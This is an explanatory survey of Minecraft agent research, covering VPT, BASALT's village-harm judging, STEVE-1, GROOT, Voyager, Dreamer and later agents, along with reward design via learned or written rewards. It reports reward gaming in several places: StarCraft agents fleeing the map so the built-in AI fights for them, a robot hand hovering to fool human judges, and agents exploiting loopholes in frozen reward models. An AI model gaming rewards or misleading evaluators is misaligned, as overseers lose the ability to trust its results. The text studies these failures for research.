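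The evidence better fits a perception error, in which the agent was still collecting wood and mistook the villager for a tree. After attacking the villager in one episode, the agent opened its inventory, as it normally does after chopping a tree, and the inventory was empty. Images of the network's internal activity showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. In another episode, the agent hit the villager for a few seconds, then looked up and chopped the real logs. If it had learned to attack villagers for their own sake, it would probably have chased the ones that ran away.

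The two explanations are hard to separate completely because the network turns images directly into actions. Mistaking the villager for wood would lead to the same punches as attacking brown things under leaves. One could test whether the agent stops when its punches produce no log, but with a 6.4-second memory, it might start again even if it was only trying to collect wood.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the problem is perception, training on more pictures of villagers under trees could solve it. But the diamond-pickaxe reward included no penalty for hurting a villager, so even an agent that always recognized villagers would have no reason from that reward to avoid hurting one in its way.

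#### Would other agents do the same?

Jucys and colleagues compare their study to a biology lab with a single rat, because they examined only one trained model. A model retrained from a different random start might behave differently in such an unusual scene. The scene was also contrived, since Minecraft villagers don't normally stand still inside trees.

STEVE-1, an agent built on VPT that follows short written instructions, showed a related failure. When placed in a village and told to chop trees, it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. This happened with an ordinary instruction and no invisible blocks. However, it is only one demonstration, and the cause is unclear. The agent may have mistaken the wooden house for trees or treated any wood as a suitable target.

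### Habits copied from human players

Baker and colleagues noticed that the VPT model raided villages more often after they fine-tuned it on recordings of contractors building houses. They do not give a rate or explain what the raids involved. The foundation model had already learned to find villages and take rare items from their chests, which is a normal part of playing Minecraft.

The recordings may have included raids, since the contractors had ten minutes to gather materials and build. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have made the model more active overall, since it also hunted more animals and crafted far more items. Counting raids per village visited, in both the recordings and the model's play, would help distinguish these explanations.

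Behavioral cloning has no way to mark an action as undesirable. If one player in five empties a village's chests, a perfect clone does so a fifth of the time. Baker and colleagues warn generally that models trained on internet data may copy inappropriate behavior. They also note that players could write offensive messages with Minecraft blocks, but expect this to be too rare for the model to reproduce.

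BASALT bans harming the village, which is a stricter standard than players ordinarily follow. The instructions' examples of harm do not mention chests, so a judge would have to decide whether emptying one counts. A team that started from VPT had to remove habits that were acceptable in the videos VPT was trained on. The organizers' recordings could help, because the players in them had read the rules.

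Reinforcement learning could also remove a bad habit, but the penalty that protected VPT's unused skills works against this. If the pretrained policy has a 10 percent chance of opening a villager's chest, cutting this to one in a million gives a divergence of 1.06, which grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. The penalty discourages the agent from forgetting how to loot just as it does with smelting iron, because people do both. A team would have to remove the looting from the pretrained policy first, or exempt such situations from the penalty.

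### Why a useless agent can look harmless

The judges of the 2022 contest answered a separate question about harm to the village. Milani and colleagues turn the answers into a factor called "Least Village Harm", on which a higher score means less damage. They recommend using the random agent to check whether judges' answers make sense, since it should score poorly on everything except "Least Village Harm".

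An agent that presses buttons at random almost never breaks even one log, so it can hardly damage a wooden house. It also stays near its starting point and rarely meets an animal pen. It could hit a villager by accident, since that takes only one click, but it would rarely be close enough and facing the right way.

A capable agent has many more opportunities to do damage. Suppose one agent stands still, while another finishes an animal pen in 60 percent of attempts and harms the village in 10 percent. The idle agent causes less harm, but it is useless. A better measure is the share of attempts in which an agent finishes the pen without harming the village. The idle agent scores zero, and the builder scores between 50 and 60 percent, depending on how many of its harmful attempts also produced a finished pen.

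This combined measure counts a failed attempt that kills a villager the same as one in which nothing happens, so researchers need the harm rate as well, preferably from agents of similar ability. The ratings may also understate harm by agents that move around a lot, since judges who skipped through long recordings could have missed some of it.

### The debate over Minecraft as an alignment test

BASALT gives an agent examples of what people want in Minecraft and then tests it in the same game. In an online discussion, Yonatan Cale proposed testing whether values a model had learned elsewhere would carry over to Minecraft. Cale started from two stories about language models playing the game. In one, a player asks for wood and the model chops down the player's tree house. In the other, a player asks for protection and the model walls the player in.

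Chess has a clear way to win, so it is hard to imagine an agent that plays chess well but in the wrong spirit. Minecraft doesn't, and an agent could be very good at gathering gold while making the world miserable for everyone else. Cale's test has three steps:

1. Researchers apply an alignment method to a model without using any examples from Minecraft. The method could be reinforcement learning from human feedback, which produced InstructGPT.
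2. They train the model to play well using only goals that a program can check, such as filling a chest with gold, killing the dragon or gathering 100 villagers in one place. They give it no feedback on whether a waterfall is pretty or whether other players are having fun.
3. The model plays with people, and the researchers see whether the game is still enjoyable and whether the tree house survives.

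Cale was not optimistic that human feedback would generalize this well, but wanted an experiment whose result could change minds on either side.

Rohin Shah, the lead organizer of BASALT, doubted that the second step could leave out human preferences. People have to tell the model what they want somehow, and Shah thought models could not yet understand this in Minecraft without game-specific training. Shah also found the line between capability and alignment fuzzy. Learning from human feedback is a central method for BASALT, and if using it in Minecraft counts only as teaching the agent to play, it is unclear what would count as alignment work.

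The first doubt is practical, and better models could remove it. The second is harder to settle, because knowing that a tree house belongs to somebody is part of both understanding the game and respecting what the player wants. Cale answered by drawing the line at goals that don't require any knowledge of people.

Those goals could also be exploited, as the crafting reward was. A program that checks whether a chest contains gold can have loopholes, and a reward for gathering 100 villagers does not penalize hurting them. Training on such goals could weaken the values that the experiment is meant to test. If the model then chopped down the tree house, researchers would not know whether its original values had failed to carry over or the game training had erased them. They could compare the model with a copy that had the same game training but no alignment training, and check both models' values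 outside Minecraft before and after the game training.

Other participants raised objections about what a result would mean:

- Minecraft is not really unfamiliar to a language model, which has probably read many descriptions of good and bad behavior in the game. A success would therefore be weak evidence about new situations, but a failure in a familiar one would be more worrying.
- Models know that Minecraft is a game, where pranks can be acceptable. Cale replied that the test concerned an AI assistant, which people would not expect to play pranks.
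- Some language-model agents use a command that collects a type of block without having to see it first. The model may never have known that the wood came from a tree house. STEVE-1 suggests that a more human interface doesn't fully solve this, since it saw the village through the game's camera and still destroyed a house.
- Observers can't tell from behavior alone whether a model understood the spirit of a request. Cale thought it would be enough to see whether the tree house was still standing. That would detect the harm, but the villager case shows how hard it can be to find the cause.

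One participant suggested a simpler test, in which the agent has to stay within a set area. Cale objected that such a rule is just another part of the game, like avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man. EleutherAI's *Alignment MineTest* uses Minetest, an open-source engine similar to Minecraft, to study corrigibility, which includes whether an agent lets its operators change it or shut it down. This is easier to observe than whether other players are having fun. The project was still at an early stage, adding the standard interface that researchers use to train agents.

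### Finding and correcting unwanted behavior

An agent's reward can rise as expected even while the agent exploits a flaw in its environment. Jakob Foerster and colleagues trained agents to win small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II and saw their rewards go up. When the researchers watched the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. The reward for winning was correct, so the researchers had to change how the simulator handled its boundaries.

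Watching an agent doesn't always help, because it can also learn to fool the viewer. Christiano and colleagues had people judge whether a robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Christiano and colleagues then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A BASALT agent trained on judgments of its final picture could have learned a similar trick, such as standing where a hill hides the farm it has flooded. To notice the damage, judges would need to see the village from other angles or compare it before and after.

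Finding rare behavior by watching an agent can take many episodes. Jucys and colleagues gave the VPT agent enough logs for a crafting table at the start of an episode. It picked them up in its inventory, dropped them and went to chop trees. They needed more than 500 further episodes to see this again. To have a 95 percent chance of observing a behavior that occurs once in 500 episodes, researchers need about 1,500 episodes. At 15 minutes of processor time each, that is 375 hours for a single starting situation. The villager scene took much less computation to test because the researchers built a world to expose a specific weakness they had in mind.

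Correcting the behavior was harder than finding it. Jucys and colleagues tried blocking any attack with a probability below 99 percent, since the agent's probability of attacking a real tree is often above 99.99 percent. The agent left the villager alone and still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe. It then got stuck trying to dig through the grass, because its probability of attacking the ground never reached 99 percent.

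They also tried changing the network's internal activity directly. They recorded it once in front of a tree and once in an empty field, and took the difference. Adding three times this difference made the agent punch the air where there were no trees, and it could no longer do tasks it had managed before. Subtracting it made the agent ignore a tree in front of it. Both the threshold and this method affected attacking in general, but the agent uses the same action to dig, chop wood and kill a villager. A more precise correction would have to depend on what the agent is attacking, which is what the agent got wrong.

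## Later Minecraft agents that use language models and world models

An agent that makes a poor waterfall may lack motor skill, a clear statement of the task, or a reward that separates good waterfalls from bad ones. Teams in the BASALT contests struggled with all three problems at once, so their results don't show which was the main obstacle. Later researchers usually worked on one at a time. By 2026 their agents were far more skillful than VPT and followed written instructions. But the best of them learned from programs that check whether the agent has obtained an item or killed something, and fuzzy tasks can't be checked that way.

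### MineCLIP: scoring video against a sentence

In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) wanted a reward for any task that a person can describe in a sentence. Their benchmark includes 1,560 "creative" tasks that have no simple success check, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside. They wrote 216 themselves, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated the rest with GPT-3.

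The reward comes from MineCLIP, the network that Malato and colleagues later used to score their agents. It turns a sentence into one embedding and 16 frames of video into another, and the score is the similarity between the two. Fan and colleagues trained it on 640,000 YouTube clips, each with the words spoken at that moment. The network learns to pick the right sentence for each clip:

P(sentence i goes with clip i) = exp(s(i, i) / τ) / Σ exp(s(i, j) / τ)

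Here s(i, j) is the similarity between clip i and sentence j, the sum runs over all the sentences j in a batch, and τ controls how strongly the probability favors the closest match. This extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two options to many. Nobody has to label the clips, because a player who talks about shearing a sheep is often shearing one.

To train an agent, the researchers keep one sentence fixed and, at every step, score how well the agent's latest 16 frames match it. The score can rise before the agent completes the task, which makes exploration easier. If the sentence is about shearing sheep, for example, the score can rise as soon as a sheep fills the screen.

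On eight tasks with an exact success check, the agents received this reward plus a bonus for success. They succeeded in 37 percent of attempts on average. Agents with detailed hand-written rewards succeeded in 45 percent, and agents with only the success bonus in 7 percent. MineCLIP's reward did much better than the hand-written one on hunting cows (84 against 48 percent) but much worse on shearing sheep (12 against 52 percent). Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two rewards, but with results this uneven, a test on eight tasks could easily miss a real difference.

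They also trained agents on four creative tasks: finding an ocean, finding a Nether portal (a gateway to another part of the game), digging a hole and laying a carpet. MineCLIP was the only reward for these, and it also decided whether the agent had succeeded. The 98 percent success rate for carpets therefore partly measures how well the agent maximized its own reward. To check the scorer, human judges put together 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each task. MineCLIP agreed with them almost perfectly, with F1 scores between 97 and 100. (F1 combines missed successes and false alarms into one number, and 100 is perfect.)

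Such agreement doesn't guarantee a good reward, as one of Fan and colleagues' comparisons shows. The original CLIP network, which had never trained on Minecraft videos, reached an F1 score of 98 on the ocean videos, but agents trained on its reward found an ocean in only 10 percent of attempts, as measured by MineCLIP. On digging holes, CLIP had an F1 score of 81 and its agents never succeeded. A network may recognize an ocean that fills the screen without its reward guiding an agent from a forest toward one. NotYourRL's reward model had also failed to improve its agent, although it was right on 80 percent of pairs.

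The four creative tasks have fairly clear right answers, so MineCLIP's agreement with human judges about holes and carpets is no evidence that its score would track beauty for a prompt like "build a beautiful waterfall". MineCLIP learns from what players say while they play, and players use the word "beautiful" for many different things.

### STEVE-1 and GROOT: telling the agent what to do

BASALT teams submitted a separate agent for each task, so no agent had to understand an instruction. A single agent for many tasks does, and OpenAI's attempt to steer VPT with video captions had mostly failed. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, made VPT follow short instructions for about $60 of computing. They did it in three steps:

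1. They picked random later moments in recordings of play and treated the 16 frames at each one as a goal. The policy then learned to predict the actions that had led there, given MineCLIP's embedding of those frames. If a player digs a hole, the sight of the hole becomes the goal and the digging becomes the example, without any written label.
2. A second, small network learned to turn the embedding of a sentence into the embedding of a matching video. It trained on 2,000 clips that people had described and 8,000 more instructions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers paired with clips by using MineCLIP.
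3. During play, the program computes the policy's scores for each action twice, with the goal and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

score = (1 + λ) × score with goal − λ × score without goal

Suppose an agent usually walks, and its chance of digging is 10 percent without a goal and 20 percent when the goal is to get dirt. Even with the goal, it would still mostly walk. With λ set to 5, the formula raises the chance of digging to 94 percent. Lifshitz and colleagues found the best results with λ between 5 and 7. Their agent then collected 15 times as much wood as it did without this correction.

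The STEVE-1 paper evaluated its agent with item counts, distance traveled and MineCLIP scores, without human judges. Given the relevant instruction, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT without instructions. It collected an average of 9 blocks of dirt when prompted with "get dirt" and 27 with a longer prompt that repeated the request in several ways.

When Lifshitz and colleagues trained STEVE-1's network on the same data, starting from random weights instead of VPT's, it learned to collect dirt but could not find and chop down trees. Most of STEVE-1's skills came from VPT, and its own training taught it when to use them.

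STEVE-1 almost never built a tower when the researchers asked for one directly, but it succeeded half the time when they first prompted it to collect dirt for a fixed period and then to build. A goal of 16 frames covers less than a second, so it can show a finished tower but not the steps to build it.

*GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a longer video as the instruction. Its agent compresses a video of a person doing the task into a goal embedding, then tries to do the same task in a different landscape. Two networks are trained together on recordings. One produces the embedding, and the other is a policy that predicts the player's actions from it. A Kullback-Leibler penalty discourages the first network from storing details that can't be predicted from the earlier part of the recording. Without this penalty, the agent collected about half as much seagrass.

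GROOT's evaluation came closest to BASALT's. Fifteen students made 1,500 comparisons between videos of agents and people on 30 tasks, and the researchers calculated both Elo and TrueSkill ratings:

| Competitor | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Human players | 34.2 |
| GROOT | 29.1 |
| STEVE-1, instructed by video | 25.8 |
| STEVE-1, instructed by text | 24.6 |
| VPT, early-game model | 22.2 |
| VPT, foundation model | 20.7 |
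| VPT, diamond-pickaxe agent | 19.2 |

The uncertainties are about 1 point or less, so GROOT's lead over STEVE-1 and the gap between GROOT and human players are convincing. VPT's most heavily trained version came last. Training on one reward had made it worse at almost everything else. Wherever Cai and colleagues placed it, it started looking for trees, a step toward mining diamonds.

The students, who belonged to the researchers' own project group, made narrower judgments than BASALT's judges because each task came with a ranking of outcomes. For a snow golem, a finished golem ranked highest, followed by an attempt with both kinds of block, one with a single kind, and one with neither. Most of these rankings could almost be turned into a program. Instruction videos also leave fuzzy tasks underspecified. A video of a fine waterfall shows one way to make it, but doesn't show whether the height,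 the cliff or the sunset made it good. Cai and colleagues found that GROOT was sensitive to the choice of video and suggested using human feedback to bring its goals closer to what people mean.

### Voyager: programs in place of key presses

STEVE-1 needed a person to split the tower task into two prompts, but a language model can do this planning itself. In Voyager, which Wang, Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, GPT-4 proposes the next task, writes a short program for it, and revises the program using error messages and a text description of the game. A separate call to GPT-4 checks whether the task succeeded. Voyager saves working programs in a library so that later programs can reuse them. It collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier language-model agents with the same interface and made some tools up to 15.3 times as fast.

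These programs control the game through a software interface that looks up nearby blocks, finds a path to them and crafts an item with one command. Voyager therefore never had to learn to aim at a trunk and hold down a button for 60 steps. *3A-VLA* (2026) describes such interfaces as privileged, since a player at a keyboard doesn't have them, and BASALT's rules banned this kind of information. Voyager's results show that a language model can plan a long chain of crafting steps if other software handles the movement, but they don't show whether an agent can learn to act from pixels.

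Voyager also couldn't see what it built, because the version of GPT-4 it used accepted only text. When it built a house, a person looked at the structure and described what was wrong, and Voyager then rewrote its program. This is learning from human feedback only in a very loose sense, since a few sentences of criticism changed the agent's behavior without any reward or training. This method works only if a program can carry out the correction.

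*MineEvolve* (2026) applies similar planning to an agent that presses keys. A language model writes the plan and STEVE-1 carries out each step. When a step fails repeatedly, the system records what happened and stores a remedy. If the agent keeps moving near a block without collecting it, the remedy may be to clear whatever is in the way. If crafting fails because there is no crafting table, the system adds a step to the plan.

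On 70 crafting tasks with GPT-5.5 as the planner, MineEvolve succeeded 54.9 percent of the time. DEPS, an older planning method, succeeded 31.7 percent of the time with the same language model and motor policy. Replacing GPT-5.5 with GLM-4.7, the weakest planner for MineEvolve, lowered its success rate only to 48.4 percent, so feedback mattered more than the choice of language model. But the feedback consists of changes in position, inventory and crafting progress. If an agent poured its water over an ugly slope, the system would have nothing to correct because the agent would get no error message.

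### Dreamer: practice inside a learned simulation

Unlike Voyager and STEVE-1, DreamerV3 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) learned to find diamonds without knowledge from human text or play. It trains a world model, a network that predicts how the game will respond to an action and what reward will follow. The policy then trains on short sequences generated by the world model, so it needs far fewer steps in the real game than ordinary reinforcement learning does. Rahtz and colleagues' apple-collecting agent also used a learned simulation, but people trained its reward model, while DreamerV3 got its rewards from the game.

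DreamerV3's task was easier than VPT's in two ways, so comparisons between them need care. DreamerV3 chose from 25 ready-made actions, including single actions that craft an item, whereas VPT had to drag items around a menu with the mouse. The DreamerV3 researchers also made blocks break much faster, which largely removed the obstacle that kept VPT's randomly initialized agent from collecting logs.

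Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), went back to controlling the game with a mouse and keyboard. It still relied on human play, because its world model learned from about 2,500 hours of OpenAI's contractor recordings. Its achievement was to find diamonds without practicing in the game, as the policy improved only inside the learned simulation.

| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
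| Human play | 70,000 hours of online video, plus contractor recordings | None | About 2,500 hours of contractor recordings |
| Practice in the real game | 1.4 million episodes | 100 million steps per run | None |
| Actions | Mouse and keyboard | 25 actions, with one-step crafting and faster block breaking | Mouse and keyboard |
| Reward | Points for each item, up to a useful quantity | 1 point for the first of each of 12 items, with a small adjustment for health | Predicted by a network from events in the recordings |
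| Diamonds | Almost 20% of episodes after training | At least one in 24 of 40 training runs | 0.7% of episodes |

The last row can't be used to rank the agents, because they were trained and measured differently. DreamerV3's total of 50 episodes with a diamond covers all of its runs, including early training, when the agent could do very little, while VPT's figure covers only the finished agent. Dreamer 4 used far less human play than VPT and could not correct its mistakes by trying things out in the game.

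DreamerV3 overcame a hard exploration problem without human data, but it had easier controls and a reward for every stage. All three agents were rewarded for progress toward the diamond. The waterfall task has no such list of stages, so a better world model would help an agent practice, but the agent would still need another way to learn what to practice.

### Agents from 2025 and 2026

Most recent agents start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on a huge number of images and texts. Researchers train it further to output key presses and mouse movements. The earlier training gives the model general knowledge, such as what a furnace is, and the ability to interpret written instructions.

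A common test covers more than 800 short tasks in three groups: finding and mining blocks, crafting and smelting in the game's menus, and combat. *GROW* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists success rates for many agents. The table adds to these the results of *3A-VLA*, which gives the same figures for the earlier agents.

| Agent | Mining | Crafting and smelting | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 6.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
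| STEVE-1 | 8.0% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| JARVIS-VLA (2025) | 30.0% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| OpenHA (2025) | 30.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% |
| 3A-VLA (2026) | 33.5% | 34.8% | 35.4% |
| GROW (2026) | 59.6% | 68.4% | 49.0% |

Unlike VPT, STEVE-1 can process instructions, but it scores only slightly higher. On most of these tasks, being given instructions helped little because the agent lacked the skills to carry them out. Scores rose more with vision-language models and then with reinforcement learning.

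JARVIS-VLA, OpenHA and 3A-VLA learn mainly by imitation. 3A-VLA learned from only about 50 hours of play. During training, its network also predicts a few keywords for the player's intention and a coarse map of the important objects on screen. Training gives more weight to recorded actions when the keywords and the map fit together. On a smaller set of 30 tasks, these additions raised 3A-VLA's average success rate from 24.6 to 40.4 percent. Voggite had also reweighted its recordings in 2022, but by how rare each action was.

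#### Reinforcement learning on eight checked tasks

GROW adds reinforcement learning with a programmed success check. After imitation, Wu and colleagues chose eight tasks, including crafting a furnace and killing a skeleton. A program watched for the new item or the kill and gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent made several attempts at the same task, and each action got a share of the final reward that shrank with its distance from the end:

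reward of an action = 0.995^(steps left) × result

Training then compares each action's reward with the average over all the attempts. Suppose the agent makes two attempts of 200 steps and only one succeeds. The average reward is 0.32. The last action of the successful attempt gets 1, which is 0.68 above average, and an action 100 steps earlier gets 0.61, which is 0.29 above. Every action in the failed attempt gets 0, which is 0.32 below. Training makes those two actions from the successful attempt more likely and the actions in the failed attempt less likely. If both attempts fail, all the differences are zero and the agent learns nothing. The method therefore needs a policy that already succeeds sometimes, for the same reason that VPT's reinforcement learning did.

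Practice on eight tasks also improved the others:

| Task group | Practiced tasks, before and after | Other tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 35% → 90% | 42% → 59% |
| Crafting and smelting | 10% → 93% | 21% → 68% |
| Combat | 45% → 85% | 20% → 48% |

This suggests a way around part of the reward problem. A team could train an agent on tasks whose success can be checked, such as placing a block where it was told to, and hope that the skill carries over to building houses. If it did, the agent would be better at building but still wouldn't know which houses people prefer. Such practice can also narrow an agent, as it did with VPT's diamond-pickaxe agent, but that agent practiced only one goal, while GROW practiced eight under separate instructions.

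#### Longer tasks

*HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar agent with a planner. GPT-4o chooses the next short task, a vision-language model carries it out with mouse and keyboard, and a detector signals when the task seems complete. The agent succeeded in 85 percent of 60 attempts at 20 short tasks. It averaged 37.4 percent on a second test, but this result can't be compared with GROW's. The paper's scores for older agents on the second test match those on 3A-VLA's set of 30 tasks, where 3A-VLA averaged 40.4 percent.

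Like Wu and colleagues, Tang and colleagues trained their agent with rewards from the game's own data. They considered using a vision-language model as the judge but decided against it because of cost and efficiency. Training with the game-data rewards raised success on the 20 short tasks from 65 to 81 percent, but success on long tasks stayed at 14 percent. The full planning system, which includes a memory and checks on completed steps, raised long-task success to 25 percent, from 11 percent with a simpler handover between steps. Better motor skill alone may therefore not be enough to build a house, which takes people more than six minutes.

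Human judges did not assess attempts at BASALT's four tasks in any of the evaluations of STEVE-1, GROOT, MineEvolve, 3A-VLA, GROW or HiSTEVE. The best of these agents can very likely walk to a cliff and empty a bucket more reliably than the 2022 baseline. But their scores are counts of kills and items, which would not have revealed GoUp's weakness in choosing a location. BEDD's videos of the 2022 competitors would allow a direct comparison with the newer agents.

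### Rewards from models that watch or write code

A vision-language model could judge success on tasks that have no built-in success check. Tang and colleagues' tests of their completion detector suggest how accurate such a model would have to be. They showed several models short sequences of frames and asked whether a task such as mining or smelting was complete. GPT-4o was right 70 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 78 percent. A much smaller network trained only for this reached 86 percent.

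GPT-5.5's accuracy of 78 percent makes it a poor source of reward for an agent that rarely succeeds. It recognized 76 percent of completed tasks and wrongly accepted 20 percent of unfinished ones, even though these tasks have a definite answer. Suppose the agent succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts and the model classifies the end of each. It would reward about 8 successes and 18 failures, so about 70 percent of the rewards would go to failed attempts. The agent could also learn which failures look most like success.

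#### Sportsmanship in Gran Turismo

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used models in a way that tolerates more errors. Their instruction for a racing agent included a fuzzy part: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Each round had four steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions as code, and the system selected five of them.
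2. Reinforcement learning trained one agent on each of the five.
3. GPT-4.1 compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and a Bradley-Terry model turned its ten choices into a ranking.
4. One of the researchers watched the best agent and wrote comments, which GPT-4o used to write the next set of reward functions.

The vision model only picks the best of five finished agents and never rewards individual actions. A wrong answer on one pair therefore may not change the winner, and the agents don't train directly against the model's judgments. They can still exploit loopholes in the reward code, but a person has a chance to notice and report it.

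After four rounds, the researchers trained a final agent. They repeated the whole process ten times:

| Method | Acceptable agents | Agents that placed better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained agents per round, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One trained agent per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five trained agents per round, with a language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

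GT Sophy is Sony's champion-level racing agent, with a reward function that experts had refined over time. The human comments had the largest effect on whether an agent was acceptable, and they took very little effort, since one person watched one agent per round. When a language model wrote the comments instead, the reward functions tended to get worse from round to round.

However, Ma and colleagues counted an agent as "acceptable" if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. They note that human experts usually judge sportsmanship in agents meant for release, but their main result depends on two measurable signs of good conduct. A study of the waterfall task would use a similar measure if it counted blocks of falling water.

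They tested the vision model against people. Ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents, and two people agreed on 79 percent of pairs. GPT-4.1 agreed with them on 74 percent when it had both video and driving data, but on only 63 percent with video alone. Guessing would give 50 percent. The video-only result matters for Minecraft because the game's numerical data captures very little of what makes a waterfall beautiful, so a model has to judge it from the picture. Newer models may judge video better, as GPT-5.5 did in Tang and colleagues' test.

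Writing the reward code would also be harder in Minecraft. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of named variables describing the state of the race, and GPT-4o wrote code that combined them. BASALT's rules did not allow such a list. A language model with full access to the game could write the rules about falling water and damaged farms in a few seconds and revise them after each comment, but it would still need variables related to beauty.

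#### Checks and graded criteria

*Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, with agents that do office work such as writing reports from spreadsheets. It uses language models to split each task into pass-or-fail requirements and qualities judged by degree. BASALT's judging form similarly mixed yes-or-no questions with comparisons. For the waterfall task, a requirement might be that water is falling at the end, and a graded quality might be how well the picture frames the waterfall.

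Every criterion comes with a procedure that must point to its evidence. Before anyone uses the reward, language models try to break it with examples that should pass, examples that should fail and near misses. The system accepts a repair only if it fixes an error without causing a new one in a case that was previously judged correctly. The reward then stays fixed while the agent revises its work, so that people can tell whether the agent has improved. It is updated between rounds because an agent can settle into a loophole if the reward never changes, as Ibarz and colleagues found with their frozen reward models.

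On two sets of office tasks, the rewards were consistent with the official grader's ranking for 82 and 81 percent of pairs of outputs. The share of tasks the agent completed in all three attempts rose from 45 to 54 percent on one set and from 78 to 84 percent on the other. These gains came from revising outputs and choosing among them. Feng and colleagues did not use the rewards to train an agent by reinforcement learning, which would make the agent far more likely to exploit any loophole their tests had missed.
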